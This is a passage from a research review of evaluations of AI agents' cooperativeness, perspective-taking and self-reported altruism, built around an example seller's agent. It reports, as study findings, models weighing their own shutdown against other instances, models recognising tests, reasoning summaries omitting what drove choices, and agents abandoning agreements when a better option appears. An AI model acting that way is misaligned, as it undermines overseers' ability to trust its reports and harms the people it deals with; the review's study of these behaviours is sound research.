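| Players can sign contracts for payments | 0.80 |

In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified their choices by their own gain and by what strategic players would do, so cooperation here is a sign of competence. The models and their instructions were the same for the 0.80 and the 0.07, so the higher figure does not show greater kindness.

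Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) seems to contradict this, having found a cooperative bias in 10 of 12 combinations of four models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and three prompts. Each model wrote 25 strategies for a prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive attitude, 25 with a cooperative one and 25 with a neutral one. A program then played the strategies against each other, so the models did not play the game themselves. The scores went into a simulated population of 12 agents, four per attitude, in which successful attitudes spread until one had taken over. "Cooperative bias" means that the cooperative attitude took over more often than either of the others in 500 runs. The neutral attitude came first in the other two combinations, once by only four runs.

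| | Tewolde and colleagues, single rounds | Zúñiga Bolívar |
|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | A choice of action | A written strategy |
| Instruction | Maximise your own points | Be aggressive, cooperative or neutral |
| Rounds | 1 | 1,000 |
| Payoffs (both cooperate, lone cooperator, lone defector, both defect) | 2, 0, 3, 1 | 3, 0, 5, 1 |
| Opponents | Every tested model | Strategies by the same model |
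| Result counted | How often models cooperate | Which attitude takes over |

The payoffs explain little of the difference. If anything, the second set makes cooperation harder, because a player who expects cooperation needs a w of two thirds to cooperate, instead of one half. The number of rounds matters far more, because over 1,000 rounds a selfish player does better by cooperating with a partner who retaliates. The cooperative strategies did retaliate. With the plainest prompt, those by GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated in under 3% of rounds against aggressive opponents and in all rounds against each other. The cooperative attitude spread because these strategies averaged 3 points a round among themselves, while aggressive strategies averaged about 1 against everyone.

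Results for the neutral attitude come closest to showing a model's own inclination. Under the plainest prompt, neutral strategies cooperated with each other in 88% to 100% of rounds. But a selfish strategist would also write a cooperative strategy for a game this long, so the two studies are compatible, and neither gives much evidence of concern for others.

The instruction probably matters too. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of trials in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma but only about half the time in Tewolde and colleagues' version, which is the same game with every payoff divided by 100. Tewolde and colleagues told the model to maximise its own points and had it reason in writing before choosing. Li and Shirado did neither, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the instruction from that of the written reasoning. Defection in *CoopEval* is still poor evidence of selfishness, because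 a model told to maximise its points is following its instructions when it defects, and a loyal delegate might well do the same.

### Longer memory

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that showing models more past rounds often reduced cooperation, even though repetition supports cooperation only if players remember what happened. They had seven open models play copies of themselves in the same four games for up to 500 rounds, and varied the number of past rounds the models could see from 0 to 80. They told the models to aim for long-term rewards and said that another round was 99% likely. Cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or above in the other ten.

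Cooperation usually rose when models were shown one previous round instead of none. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma 3 12B cooperated in 3% of rounds with no history and in 100% when shown the previous round. Concern for the partner would not need a memory, so strategy better explains that jump. Cooperation declined with longer histories. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated in 92% of rounds in the same game when shown two previous rounds and in 21% when shown 80.

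Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the record or its contents caused the decline. In the trust game they kept 80 rounds visible but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tried. The decline therefore seems to come from old defections in the record. When they paired an agent that saw 80 rounds with one that saw two, the first cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout.

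Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In one game with 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time when it answered directly and 7% of the time when it reasoned first. This is an extreme case because the researchers chose the game that strained each model most. After they trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds, it cooperated far more in all four games. But 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to conclude that it should cooperate, along with learning the reasoning.

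An agent that deals with the same people for months will build up this kind of record. If a misunderstanding over one sale stays in the log, the agent may treat Tom worse because of it long after Maria would have forgotten it.

### Designs that separate concern from strategy

Since a single cooperation rate fits several explanations, researchers vary the game so that the explanations predict different behaviour. The table shows what each explanation would predict in an idealised case.

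| Reason for cooperating | One anonymous round | Many rounds with a partner who reciprocates | Same payoffs in new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the other player | Cooperates if w is high enough | Cooperates | No change |
| Strategy | Defects | Cooperates | No change |
| A learned script | Cooperates if the game looks familiar | Cooperates if the game looks familiar | May change |
| Failure to see the incentive | May cooperate | May cooperate | May change |

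Changing the number of rounds mainly separates concern for the other player from strategy. By that test, the 2026 models in *CoopEval* cooperate for strategic reasons, at least when told to maximise points. Rewording the game can show whether a model is following a script. One of Zúñiga Bolívar's prompts disguised the prisoner's dilemma as an ordinary situation, such as a trade negotiation, and the resulting strategies were later translated back into the game. The disguise raised the share of runs in which the aggressive attitude took over from 2% to 24% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 2% to 5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

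Tests against exploitative opponents show how much a cooperative agent would lose. In Tewolde and colleagues' single rounds, GPT-4o's average payoff was −0.13 on the scale above, worse than if everyone had defected, because the other models exploited it. Zúñiga Bolívar made the test harsher by starting with eight aggressive agents out of 12. Without errors, the aggressive attitude took over in 12% to 65% of runs, always less than its two-thirds starting share. When the program flipped 10% of all moves at random, the range rose to 52% to 77%, because strategies that protect themselves by punishing defection also punished accidental defections.

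*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) combined several of these methods. The researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 that they were instances on a platform where each had to earn credits and pay 10 per round for upkeep. An instance whose balance fell below zero would shut down permanently. The models chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to them and to another instance. The researchers varied what they told the models about the other instance and whether future partners would see the choice.

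If a model behaves differently when its choices are public, that suggests it is acting strategically, because publicity affects its reputation but not the other instance's interests. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 gave up more credits when their choices were public. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed. In private it already valued credits for nearly any other instance as highly as its own, and it accepted its own shutdown to keep the other running. The exception was an instance that spent its spare credits on video games. Claude was more willing to let that instance shut down.

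In the reverse test, Perrault and Wilder changed only the label for the other instance, calling it either the model's "continuation" or its "fork". Sol often accepted its own shutdown if a continuation would get 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Strategy cannot explain the difference, because both instances were equally useful to Sol. Perrault and Wilder take it as a sign of concern that depends on how close the other seems. Sol could also be following a script, since in ordinary English a continuation of oneself is still oneself, while a fork is somebody else. If the label had made no difference, the test would have been uninformative, because a model may care equally about both.

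Perrault and Wilder also compared the models' choices with the reasons the models gave. Several of the shifts in Sol's behaviour were almost absent from the reasoning summaries that OpenAI provides, so asking the model why it cooperated would have missed them. They stress that small changes in framing can greatly alter what current models do in such settings, and they offer the designs mainly for future models with steadier dispositions.

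### Ability profiles from Melting Pot

Another approach uses varied games and separates the causes statistically. Melting Pot is a suite of two-dimensional game worlds in which agents meet unfamiliar partners. In a contest built on it, 23 teams entered programs, some trained and some hand-written, and the organisers scored them on 51 new scenarios. The organisers had also labelled each scenario with the social demands it made, from a list of 16 that included reciprocity and forgiveness. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues used these labels in *Beyond the high score* (2025) to work out why an entry scored as it did.

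They dropped duplicates and kept the seven demands that went with lower scores. For each entry they estimated seven abilities, θ, and a base rate, ρ, which stands for how well the entry does when a demand is absent. The predicted score is a product of seven factors, one per demand:

predicted score = product of (θ for each demand present, ρ for each demand absent)

Suppose an entry has ρ = 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.6. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, its predicted score is 0.95⁷, or 0.70. If the scenario requires only reciprocity, the predicted score is 0.95⁶ × 0.6, or 0.44. Because the factors multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. The analysis runs this calculation backwards to estimate abilities from scores, so an entry whose scores drop sharply whenever reciprocity is needed gets a low reciprocity ability.

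The highest-scoring entries had high base rates, meaning they did well in scenarios that required no social abilities. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimated abilities in reciprocity and in following conventions, so the leaderboard was not a reliable ranking of cooperativeness. The contest's organisers reported that the winner used a policy hand-written for each world.

The profiles also have limits. Some demands appeared in only a few scenarios, and for several entries the demands predicted the scores poorly, so Tešić and colleagues left those entries out. They chose the demands partly because scores fell when they were present, so some of the result follows from how they chose the demands. The profiles describe abilities, but an agent that can reciprocate well may do so only when it benefits.

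### The case against more toy games

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, argues that testing models on the prisoner's dilemma again is unlikely to be helpful. Results from simple games generalise badly to complicated situations, and in complicated games it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Models respond to framing that should be irrelevant, and the classic games were probably in their training data. Many models are also weak strategists, so they may cooperate because they fail to pursue a goal, which an evaluator could mistake for safety. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

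Later evidence supports some of these objections better than others. The objection about weak strategy fits GPT-4o, which sometimes worked out that defecting was best and then chose at random to stay unpredictable. It fits newer models less well, at least in simple games, because they defect in single rounds and cooperate when contracts make cooperating the better choice. It is harder to rule out that models learned the games in training. Tewolde and colleagues left out the games' names and replaced the actions' names with neutral tags, but a model can still recognise a payoff table. Their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers suspect this is because the game is either simple or common in training text.

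To measure test recognition, Perrault and Wilder recently counted how many of 400 responses from each model mentioned, in the reasoning or the stated rationale, that the situation might be a test, a simulation or otherwise artificial.

| Model | Choices private | Choices public | Told that it is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 5% | 29% |

GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being evaluated in only 4 of its 400 responses across all conditions. In the condition shown in the last column, the prompt stated outright that this was an evaluation, and most responses still didn't mention it. The other columns are therefore minimum figures for how often models recognized the evaluation. GLM's rates may be higher partly because its full reasoning can be read, while the other two companies release at most summaries.

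It is still unclear whether recognizing an evaluation makes models more or less cooperative. Sol and GLM cooperated less when a prompt told them about the evaluation, but the same prompt defined success as the average number of credits a model obtained, so they may have been responding to the new goal. A cleaner experiment would tell models about the evaluation without changing their goal.

### Testing one property at a time

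The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes testing the properties that produce cooperation, rather than treating cooperation as a single trait. It sorts these properties into five groups: motives, such as altruism, spite and impartiality; the ability to model oneself and others; communication and commitment; the handling of social norms; and strategic skill, which includes exploitability. Researchers would use many different tasks to measure how far an agent has a given property, and would separately study how that property affects the outcome when agents interact. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later version of the proposal, adds properties that appear only in relation to other agents.

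For Maria's agent, this approach would replace a cooperation rate with separate measurements of whether it gives up a little of her money when Tom would gain a lot, whether it keeps her limit private, and whether it stops making concessions to a buyer who never makes any. An evaluator could check each of these in an ordinary sale, which looks less like a test than a payoff table does. The weak point is the list of properties, because if researchers define one badly or leave out one that matters, they may have to redo the measurements that relied on the list.

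Games would then be a way to check predictions. If separate tests show that two agents are equally altruistic but only one is easy to exploit, the easily exploited agent should lose more in a simulated market that contains exploiters. If it doesn't, either the tests measured the wrong thing or they left out an important property.

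## Perspective-taking tests: understanding another's interests and caring about them

Among the properties an evaluator would want to measure separately is perspective-taking, which psychologists also call theory of mind. A test with either name may measure up to three things:

- Inference is working out that Tom doesn't know about the worn brake and would want to.
- Application is using that inference, for example to predict that Tom will let his daughter ride the bicycle home.
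- Weight is how much Tom's stake counts in the agent's decision, the w of the weighted sum.

Inference and application are capabilities, while weight is a propensity. An agent needs all three to warn Tom for his own sake, but it needs only the first two to take advantage of him.

### How the same skill can help or hurt a buyer

Suppose Maria sells many bicycles and never accepts less than $200 for one. Each buyer has a private limit on what they will pay, equally likely to be anywhere between $200 and $300. An agent that cannot infer buyers' limits does best for her by asking everyone for $250, which half of them accept. An agent that can infer each buyer's limit could charge just below it, or could split the gain from each sale evenly between Maria and the buyer.

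| Agent | Maria's average gain per buyer | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot read buyers | $25 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| Reads buyers and charges their limit | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Reads buyers and splits the gain | $25 | $25 | $50 |

Understanding buyers raises the total because no sale falls through, but it does not determine who gets the money. A perspective-taking test would give the two skilled agents the same score, although one leaves buyers with nothing and the other doubles what they had.

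### Perspective-taking and empathy in human negotiations

*Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) compared perspective-taking with empathy in three studies of business students. In one study, 76 pairs negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller would need a job later and the buyer needed managers, so a lower price plus a job would suit both.

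Pairs reached a deal 76% of the time when buyers were told to consider what the seller was thinking, 54% when they were told to consider what the seller was feeling, and 39% when they were told to focus on their own role. The gap between 76% and 54% could be due to chance. Sellers were most satisfied with how they were treated when buyers had been told to consider their feelings. In a similar study without these instructions, pairs with higher scores on the perspective-taking scale of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index reached more deals, while empathy scores made no significant difference.

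In another study, a recruiter and a job candidate negotiated eight issues worth up to 13,200 points in total. Only the recruiter received special instructions.

| Recruiter's instruction | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider your own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 |
| Imagine what the candidate is thinking | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 |
| Imagine how it feels to be the candidate | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 |

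Perspective-taking enlarged the total and left the recruiter's share at about half, so both sides gained. With empathy, the recruiter's share fell to 43%. The recruiters' loss under empathy was not statistically significant, but the candidates' gain was. An employer might reasonably object to that result, since the recruiter was playing the employer's representative. *When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart* (Gilin, Maddux and colleagues, 2013) later examined whether the better approach depends on whether a contest calls for cognitive or emotional skill.

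The successful negotiators may not have read their opponents more accurately. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments that asked some participants to put themselves in another person's place before judging emotions from faces, spotting lies or predicting a partner's tastes. Overall, doing so made judgements slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations, although about two thirds of people in a separate survey expected it to help.

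Asking the other person did help. In the last experiment, people predicted their partner's answers to 20 opinion questions. The couples had been together for an average of ten years. Participants given no special instructions got an average of 4.9 answers exactly right, those who first imagined a day in their partner's life got 4.0, and those who first spent five minutes asking their partner about the topics got 8.6. The groups were about equally confident.

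The two sets of results are compatible. Eyal and colleagues suggest that perspective-taking may improve negotiations by making people more willing to cooperate. In the petrol station exercise, it may also have led buyers to ask questions, because they had to learn the seller's plans to find the deal. Maria's agent may therefore do better by asking Tom what he needs the bicycle for than by trying to imagine it.

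### False-belief stories

In the classic test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still thinks the marble is there. Children usually develop this ability between the ages of three and seven, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Frontier models now often pass tests that use short stories of this kind but do worse than people on longer ones. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that gap comes from failing to understand minds. They had a model translate each story into a list of objects and actions. An ordinary program then carried out the actions and recorded where everything was and who had seen or heard what, and the model answered the questions from this record. Claude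 Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 69% to 91% on a test about household activities, where people score about 83%, and from 59% to 89% on a test with several characters, where people score about 94%.

Yi and colleagues conclude that low scores on the harder tests mainly reflect poor reading and record-keeping. That may be slightly overstated, since tracking who has seen what is already part of inferring what they believe. Either way, an agent may score low simply because it lost track of events. In a long exchange of messages, Maria's agent could also forget whether it had told Tom about the brake.

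The dispute over whether models pass these tests by understanding or by recall goes back to 2023, when Michal Kosinski reported that language models solved many false-belief tasks. Tomer Ullman responded by making small changes to the tasks. In one task, a character reads the label "chocolate" on an opaque bag of popcorn and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, but the model still answered chocolate, evidently because it followed the familiar pattern of the story.

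The models in that exchange are long obsolete, but altered stories remain a useful check on any model whose training data may include the originals. More recent evidence makes it less likely that recall alone explains success on these tests. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open models by Trott and colleagues, in which larger models were more sensitive to what a character could be expected to know.

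### Stating an inference and applying it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories to test separately whether a model can infer what someone knows and whether it can apply that inference. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the checkout. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. One group of stories concerns hidden flaws in second-hand goods, as in Tom's situation.

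The researchers later added newer models, including GPT-5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

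All five models almost always answered correctly that the person was unaware of the hidden fact, yet they often predicted that the person would act on it. A score far below 50% in the last column means that the model consistently called an innocent purchase unreasonable. The model may have judged Mary using information she didn't have, but "reasonable" is ambiguous, so some models may have been judging the outcome.

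Gu and colleagues reminded models what the person knew by putting each model's own answer about it back into the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score then rose from 67% to 97% on predicting behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judging it. Telling it to think step by step raised the same scores only to 77% and 39%. The model could infer what the person knew and use that inference, but often didn't use it without a reminder. GPT-4o improved less, reaching only 42% on judgements with the reminder.

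Newer models may have closed this gap, but the finding still matters for interpreting an agent's behavior. An agent that sells Tom the bicycle without a warning may know that he is unaware but fail to use this to predict what he will do next, which an observer could not distinguish from indifference.

### Interactive tests

A model that answers questions about a character is still not dealing with anyone. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had models play a coordination game instead. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and must choose the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a chef, the other is a sailor, and the words are "oven", "anchor", "galley" and "day":

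- If both know each other's profession, the natural choice is "galley", which suits both.
- If only the chef knows, the chef should choose "anchor", because the sailor has no reason to think of kitchens.
- If neither knows, both should ignore their professions and choose "day".

The players win or lose together, so a failure cannot come from indifference to the partner. That makes the game a cleaner test of capability than most negotiations.

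Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. Most of the other models did so only 20–30% of the time when only one player knew, usually because that player failed to account for how little its partner knew. When neither player knew, even Gemini did poorly unless the prompt told it to consider the other's knowledge. But Gemini was the only full-size frontier model in the study, and it had written the word lists, which may have made its own choices easier to match.

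Negotiating parties must also maintain an understanding once they have reached it. Linguists call the process of establishing that both sides mean the same thing "grounding". In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied grounding in 720 four-round games between agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Two agents shared a stock of materials, and each had private projects that needed different mixtures. After exchanging up to five messages each, they ordered materials separately. If their combined orders exceeded the stock, neither earned anything.

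Every model could find the best joint plan when it worked alone with full information. In pairs, they overdrew the shared stock in 15.7% of rounds, and in 24.7% of the rounds where their goals conflicted most. In 41.7% of the overdrawn rounds, a language model that reviewed the transcripts judged that an agent had abandoned an agreement. Sometimes an agent proposed a split, then worked out its order from scratch without mentioning the proposal in its private notes. In about 6% of rounds, agents ordered equal amounts of a material although another plan would have earned the pair more in total.

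For one pair of models, Yao and colleagues then showed both agents all the projects at the start. Misunderstandings about the other side fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1.0%, but broken agreements barely changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%. So knowing what the other side wanted was not enough to make these agents keep their agreements.

Some of those broken agreements may have been deliberate. In some transcripts, an agent dropped the plan after noticing an option that was better for itself, and Yao and colleagues leave it to future work to separate lost understanding from calculated defection. Private notes that never mention the agreement suggest that the agent forgot it, while notes that weigh it against a better offer suggest defection. If Maria's agent promises Tom that he can have the bicycle on Friday, then sells it to someone else on Thursday, Tom is equally badly off whether the agent forgot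 or defected, but a developer would have to fix a different problem in each case.

### SocialEval and goals that harm others

*SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models pursue a goal equally well when it helps others and when it harms them. Screenwriters wrote 153 branching stories in which the model plays the main character and chooses a line of dialogue at each turning point. The character has a social goal that only some endings achieve. Prosocial stories involve cooperation, negotiation, assistance or sacrifice; self-interested ones involve competition; and antisocial ones involve manipulation or open conflict.

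The table shows how often people and some of the 19 models achieved the goal in the English version.

| Player | Prosocial | Self-interested | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53% | 31% | 26% |
| o1 | 53% | 31% | 26% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 52% | 30% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 25% | 18% |

People also did better in the prosocial stories than in the antisocial ones, but the gap between people and models was much larger in the antisocial stories. Successful endings made up about 13% of all endings in the prosocial stories and 15% in the antisocial ones, so the prosocial stories did not offer more ways to succeed.

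Reluctance is a plausible explanation. Chen and colleagues labelled each line as positive, neutral or negative, and found that models favoured positive lines even when these led to failure, whereas people adapted to the goal. In a separate task, the best models picked the line that showed a given social skill about 75% of the time, compared with 79% for people. These models seem to have recognised the necessary move more often than they made it.

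This is weak evidence of concern for the victims, since a model that simply prefers pleasant language would behave the same way. The comparison is also rough, because it used only 20 antisocial stories, human scores from 20 graduate students, and models from early 2025 or before. The self-interested stories may matter more for a delegate, because a model too agreeable to compete for a legitimate prize will also serve Maria badly against a tough buyer.

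### Whether understanding goes with better treatment

No published study appears to have scored a set of models on perspective-taking and then measured, in a separate task, how much weight they gave other people's interests. In the closest study, *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 ultimatum games with six models. They told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. They also asked some agents to consider their own aims, some the other player's, some both, and others just to think step by step or to answer directly. They corrected part of the analysis in October 2026.

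Proposers told to consider the other player came closer to the expected human behaviour than those told to think step by step. But proposers that answered directly came almost as close, and most effects of the reasoning instructions disappeared in a stricter analysis.

The outcome measure is a bigger obstacle, because a better score could mean worse treatment of the other player. Yadav and colleagues scored agents on how closely they matched what a person with the assigned attitude would do. They expected a greedy proposer to keep at least 70% of the money, so settling at 60–64% counted against the greedy agents.

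An older result suggests that agents that understand others better could even care about them less. In *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024), agents with less theory-of-mind ability cooperated better than those with more, perhaps because the more able ones anticipated conflict. But an agent may cooperate or refuse to for strategic reasons, so the study didn't directly measure the link between understanding and caring. Until someone does, a high perspective-taking score is no evidence that an agent will treat Tom well.

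### Asking first, then observing the choice

To separate inability from indifference, an evaluator can ask the agent about the other person's stake and then watch what it does. The reminder in *SimpleToM* is a precedent, although there the model only answered questions about a character. In the bicycle sale, the question might be what Tom knows about the brake and what could happen to whoever rides the bicycle. The evaluator needs four versions, each in new conversations. These invented results, out of 100 trials each, show three agents that behave identically in an ordinary sale:

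| Version | Agent X | Agent Y | Agent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the question with no sale to make: identifies the risk | 95 | 95 | 30 |
| Makes the sale with no question: warns Tom | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Answers the question, then makes the sale: warns Tom | 90 | 27 | 35 |
| Is told the risk, then makes the sale: warns Tom | 92 | 28 | 90 |

Agent X can infer the risk but doesn't apply the inference until something prompts it to. Agent Z can't reliably infer the risk but acts on it when told. Agent Y identifies the risk but stays silent even when given the answer, as an indifferent agent would. A benchmark that included only the ordinary sale would rate all three as equally inconsiderate.

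Agent Y might also believe that loyalty requires silence, so the instructions should say that Maria doesn't mind buyers hearing about the brake. The question itself may signal that the evaluator hopes for a warning, though a factual question about what Tom knows hints at this less than one about who could get hurt. A control group that answers an unrelated question about the bicycle would show whether any interruption has the same effect.

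The same method can reveal exploitation. For example, an agent might answer that Tom needs the bicycle by Saturday, his daughter's birthday, and then hold out for a higher price. A loyal agent might do that too, since Maria gains from it. It is more informative to check whether the agent also offers to hand over the bicycle on Friday, when Maria will be home anyway.

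## Do self-descriptions and human correlates predict what models do?

In people, a trait score predicts behaviour weakly but usually in the expected direction. Researchers have asked whether trait scores also predict models' behaviour, and in the same direction. If they did, Maria could choose between two selling agents by giving each a questionnaire.

Whether self-descriptions predict what models do depends on what the researcher compares. Human studies compare different people, but studies of models may compare different models or the same model under different prompts, and these comparisons can conflict. Suppose agent A rates its own generosity at 4.5 out of 5 and gives away $3 of $10, while agent B rates itself at 3.5 and gives $5. When both play a generous character, A rates itself at 5 and gives $4, and B rates itself at 4.5 and gives $6. When both play a miser, A rates itself at 2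 and gives $1, and B rates itself at 1.5 and gives $3. Each agent gives more when it rates itself higher, but A always rates itself higher than B and gives less. Maria needs the comparison between agents, whereas a comparison between personas shows how consistently one model plays a part.

### Traits and tasks in twelve models

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested 12 instruction-tuned models, six small and six large. Each model filled in a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. It then did four tasks adapted from psychology:

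- For risk-taking, the model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing that a bad card would end the game.
- For stereotyping, it sorted words such as "gentle" and "hostile" between two social groups.
- For honesty, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice, which gave one measure of overconfidence and one of inconsistency.
- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then answered again after the user had taken the opposite side.

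Pairing six traits with five measures gives 30 possible links per model. For most of these links, research on people suggests a direction, for example that agreeable people conform more. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the human direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreeableness matched most often, in 62% of its links and 75% of its significant ones, but the interval around the 62% included 50%.

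About 5% of links would be significant by chance alone, so self-reports and behaviour did seem to move together more often than expected, but not in a consistent direction. The analysis also compared each model with itself, across 27 combinations of three bland system prompts, three levels of randomness and three runs. This is like testing one person 27 times and checking whether they act more agreeably on days when they rate themselves slightly more agreeable. Even a good questionnaire could fail that test. None of the tasks required giving anything up for someone else, so the study provides little evidence about a welfare weight.

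The researchers then used three styles of persona prompt to tell the models to be agreeable. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply under all three, but sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. Personas high in self-regulation also changed the questionnaire answers but had no detectable effect on risk-taking.

### Claimed and chosen altruism

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared 24 models on altruism. Each model rated 15 statements about its own altruism from 1 to 7 and answered 17 either-or scenarios three times each. In one scenario, the model chooses between keeping all of $100 and donating all of it. In another, it chooses between relaxing on a free Saturday and helping a neighbour move. The scenarios had no middle option because every model always chose it in a pilot.

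The models' self-reported altruism averaged 77.5% when converted to a percentage, but they chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Andric calls this difference the calibration gap and proposes it as a standard measure for evaluating models. The gap exceeded five percentage points in 18 of the 24 models.

| Model | Claimed | Chosen | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 89.3% | 56.2% | 33.0 |
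| Mistral Nemo | 78.5% | 47.9% | 30.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.3% | 64.6% | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 70.8% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 85.4% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.2% | 62.5% | −17.3 |

The two percentages probably don't share a scale. The 77.5% is an average rating of 5.65 out of 7, rescaled so that 1 becomes 0% and 7 becomes 100%. It means that the models agreed fairly strongly with flattering statements, not that they predicted they would choose altruistically 77.5% of the time. The other percentage depends on which scenarios the researcher includes. A model that makes the altruistic choice in 11 of 17 scenarios scores 65%, but if the researcher had left out three of the scenarios where it didn't, it would score 79% and the gap would disappear.

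The questionnaire also gives higher altruism scores to models that tend to agree with statements. Only three of its 15 statements are reverse-keyed, so a model that answers 7 to everything gets a self-reported altruism score of 80%. If the same model chooses at random, it scores 50% on behaviour and has a calibration gap of 30 points, even though it has no values to misreport. A sounder test would have each model predict its own choices in the same scenarios, as Andric recommends for future evaluations.

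The scenarios also asked the model to advise a friend, a framing meant to reduce hedging, so the friend would lose the $100 or the free Saturday. Andric acknowledges that this changes what the task measures. A model that advises the friend to keep the money may be loyal to the friend rather than selfish. The framing arguably makes the task more relevant to Maria's agent than an ordinary dictator game, since the agent also weighs other people's interests against those of the person it serves. But it also means that a lower score is not clearly worse. In one scenario, for example, the choice is between swimming out to a drowning stranger and waiting for help, and waiting may be the safer advice.

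### What a sample of 24 models can show

The calibration gap compares averages, so it cannot show whether the models that claim more altruism also choose more of it. For that, Andric reports a correlation of 0.36. Its confidence interval comes from converting the correlation, r, to a quantity z whose sampling error is roughly normal, and then converting back:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.36 / 0.64) = 0.377

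standard error = 1 / √(N − 3) = 1 / √21 = 0.218

interval for z = 0.377 ± 1.96 × 0.218 = −0.05 to 0.80

interval for r = −0.05 to 0.67

Andric's published interval, −0.04 to 0.66, is almost identical. It includes zero, but it also includes correlations far stronger than those between traits and behaviour in people, so this result can't support the paper's conclusion that models' descriptions of their values do not predict what they will do. The positive correlation is not robust either. It falls from 0.36 to 0.24 when recalculated from the published scores without one model, GPT-OSS-120B.

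The same conversion shows how many models a researcher would need. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30, for which z is 0.310:

N = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.310)² + 3 ≈ 85

A study of 24 models has about a 29% chance of detecting a correlation as large as the one seen in humans. The observed correlation would have to exceed about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so a significant result would probably overestimate the true correlation if it is the same size as in humans.

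The calculation assumes 85 independent models, but models from the same company often share training data and methods. Seven of Andric's 24 models came from OpenAI. If models from the same company were correlated at 0.5 on both measures, the 24 would provide about as much information as 14 unrelated models, and the interval would widen to between −0.21 and 0.75. Andric found no significant differences between companies, so the loss of information may be smaller, but the comparison was weak because each company had only one to seven models.

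Similarity across companies causes a different problem, known as restricted range. If every model behaves alike, there are no differences in behavior for a score to correlate with. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements about empathy and three other traits into about 2,300 requests for advice, and asked ten people which course of action they preferred in each. Where people were evenly divided, repeated answers from one model still agreed more than 90% of the time on average, and single answers from ten models of different families agreed more than 83% of the time. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also reports that 20 models from ten providers had much the same preferences among tasks they then had to perform.

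If the spread of trait scores shrinks to a fraction u of its original size, a correlation of r becomes

u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

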